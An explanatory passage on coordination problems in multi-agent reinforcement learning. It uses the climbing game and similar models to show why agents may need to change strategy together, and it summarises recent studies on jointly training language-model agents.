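In the factory model, a government only has to get slightly more than half of the sectors to invest. The rest then follow because investing is profitable. The government might not have to spend anything. If it promised to cover losses and every firm believed it, they would all invest, each would earn 10, and none would make a claim. Rosenstein-Rodan similarly expected that governments with enough control over the trust could guarantee its loans at no cost.

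Such a promise wouldn't work on a policy-gradient agent, which lacks foresight. A trainer has to pay the bonus or move the agents directly.

Changing one agent is sometimes enough. Extra shooting practice for the weaker footballer alone could solve the problem, because that player already has a good partner. In the climbing game, two agents that both play safe can also improve by changing one at a time. If the second agent switches to the middle action, the reward rises from 5 to 6, and if the first then does the same, it rises to 7.

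When both agents play middle and earn 7, neither can improve alone. An agent that switches to the ambitious action while its partner plays middle gets −30, so they have to switch together to reach 11. Li and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, updating one agent at a time while the others stay fixed never makes the team worse, but the team could still stay at 7 forever.

The exploration floor that freed the lone agent in the worked model helps little here. Suppose both agents usually play middle but choose at random 10% of the time. They try the ambitious action together only once in 900 rounds. For each such success, each agent incurs the penalty about 28 times when it tries the ambitious action.

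A trainer could still get the team to a payoff of 11 by making one agent always play the ambitious action. Its partner's three options would then earn 11, −30 and 0, so the partner would soon learn to be ambitious too, and the trainer could let the first agent choose freely again. If the first agent instead alternated between the ambitious and middle actions, it would have to play the ambitious one about 77% of the time before that became the partner's best choice.

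*MAPoRL* (2025) derives a similar condition for language models, in which collaborating is worthwhile only if the partner collaborates often enough. *Large Language Models over Networks* (2026) finds that an agent trained with a fixed partner learns to work independently, possibly because the partner collaborates too rarely to meet this condition.

The largest reported benefit of joint training comes from *Stronger-MAS* (2025). An untrained agent working alone scored 5%. Training two agents separately, one to use tools and one to write code, raised their individual scores to 11% and 14.5%, but together they scored only 16%. Training them as a team raised the score to 96%. These agents weren't idle to begin with. The result shows that agents need practice with each other, but the comparison doesn't include a team whose members took turns learning while they worked together, so it doesn't show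 that all the agents must change at the same time.

Joint training also requires someone to control the whole team. Agents that work together over a network often belong to different owners, so a developer may be able to train only one of them and has to prepare it for partners it hasn't trained with.
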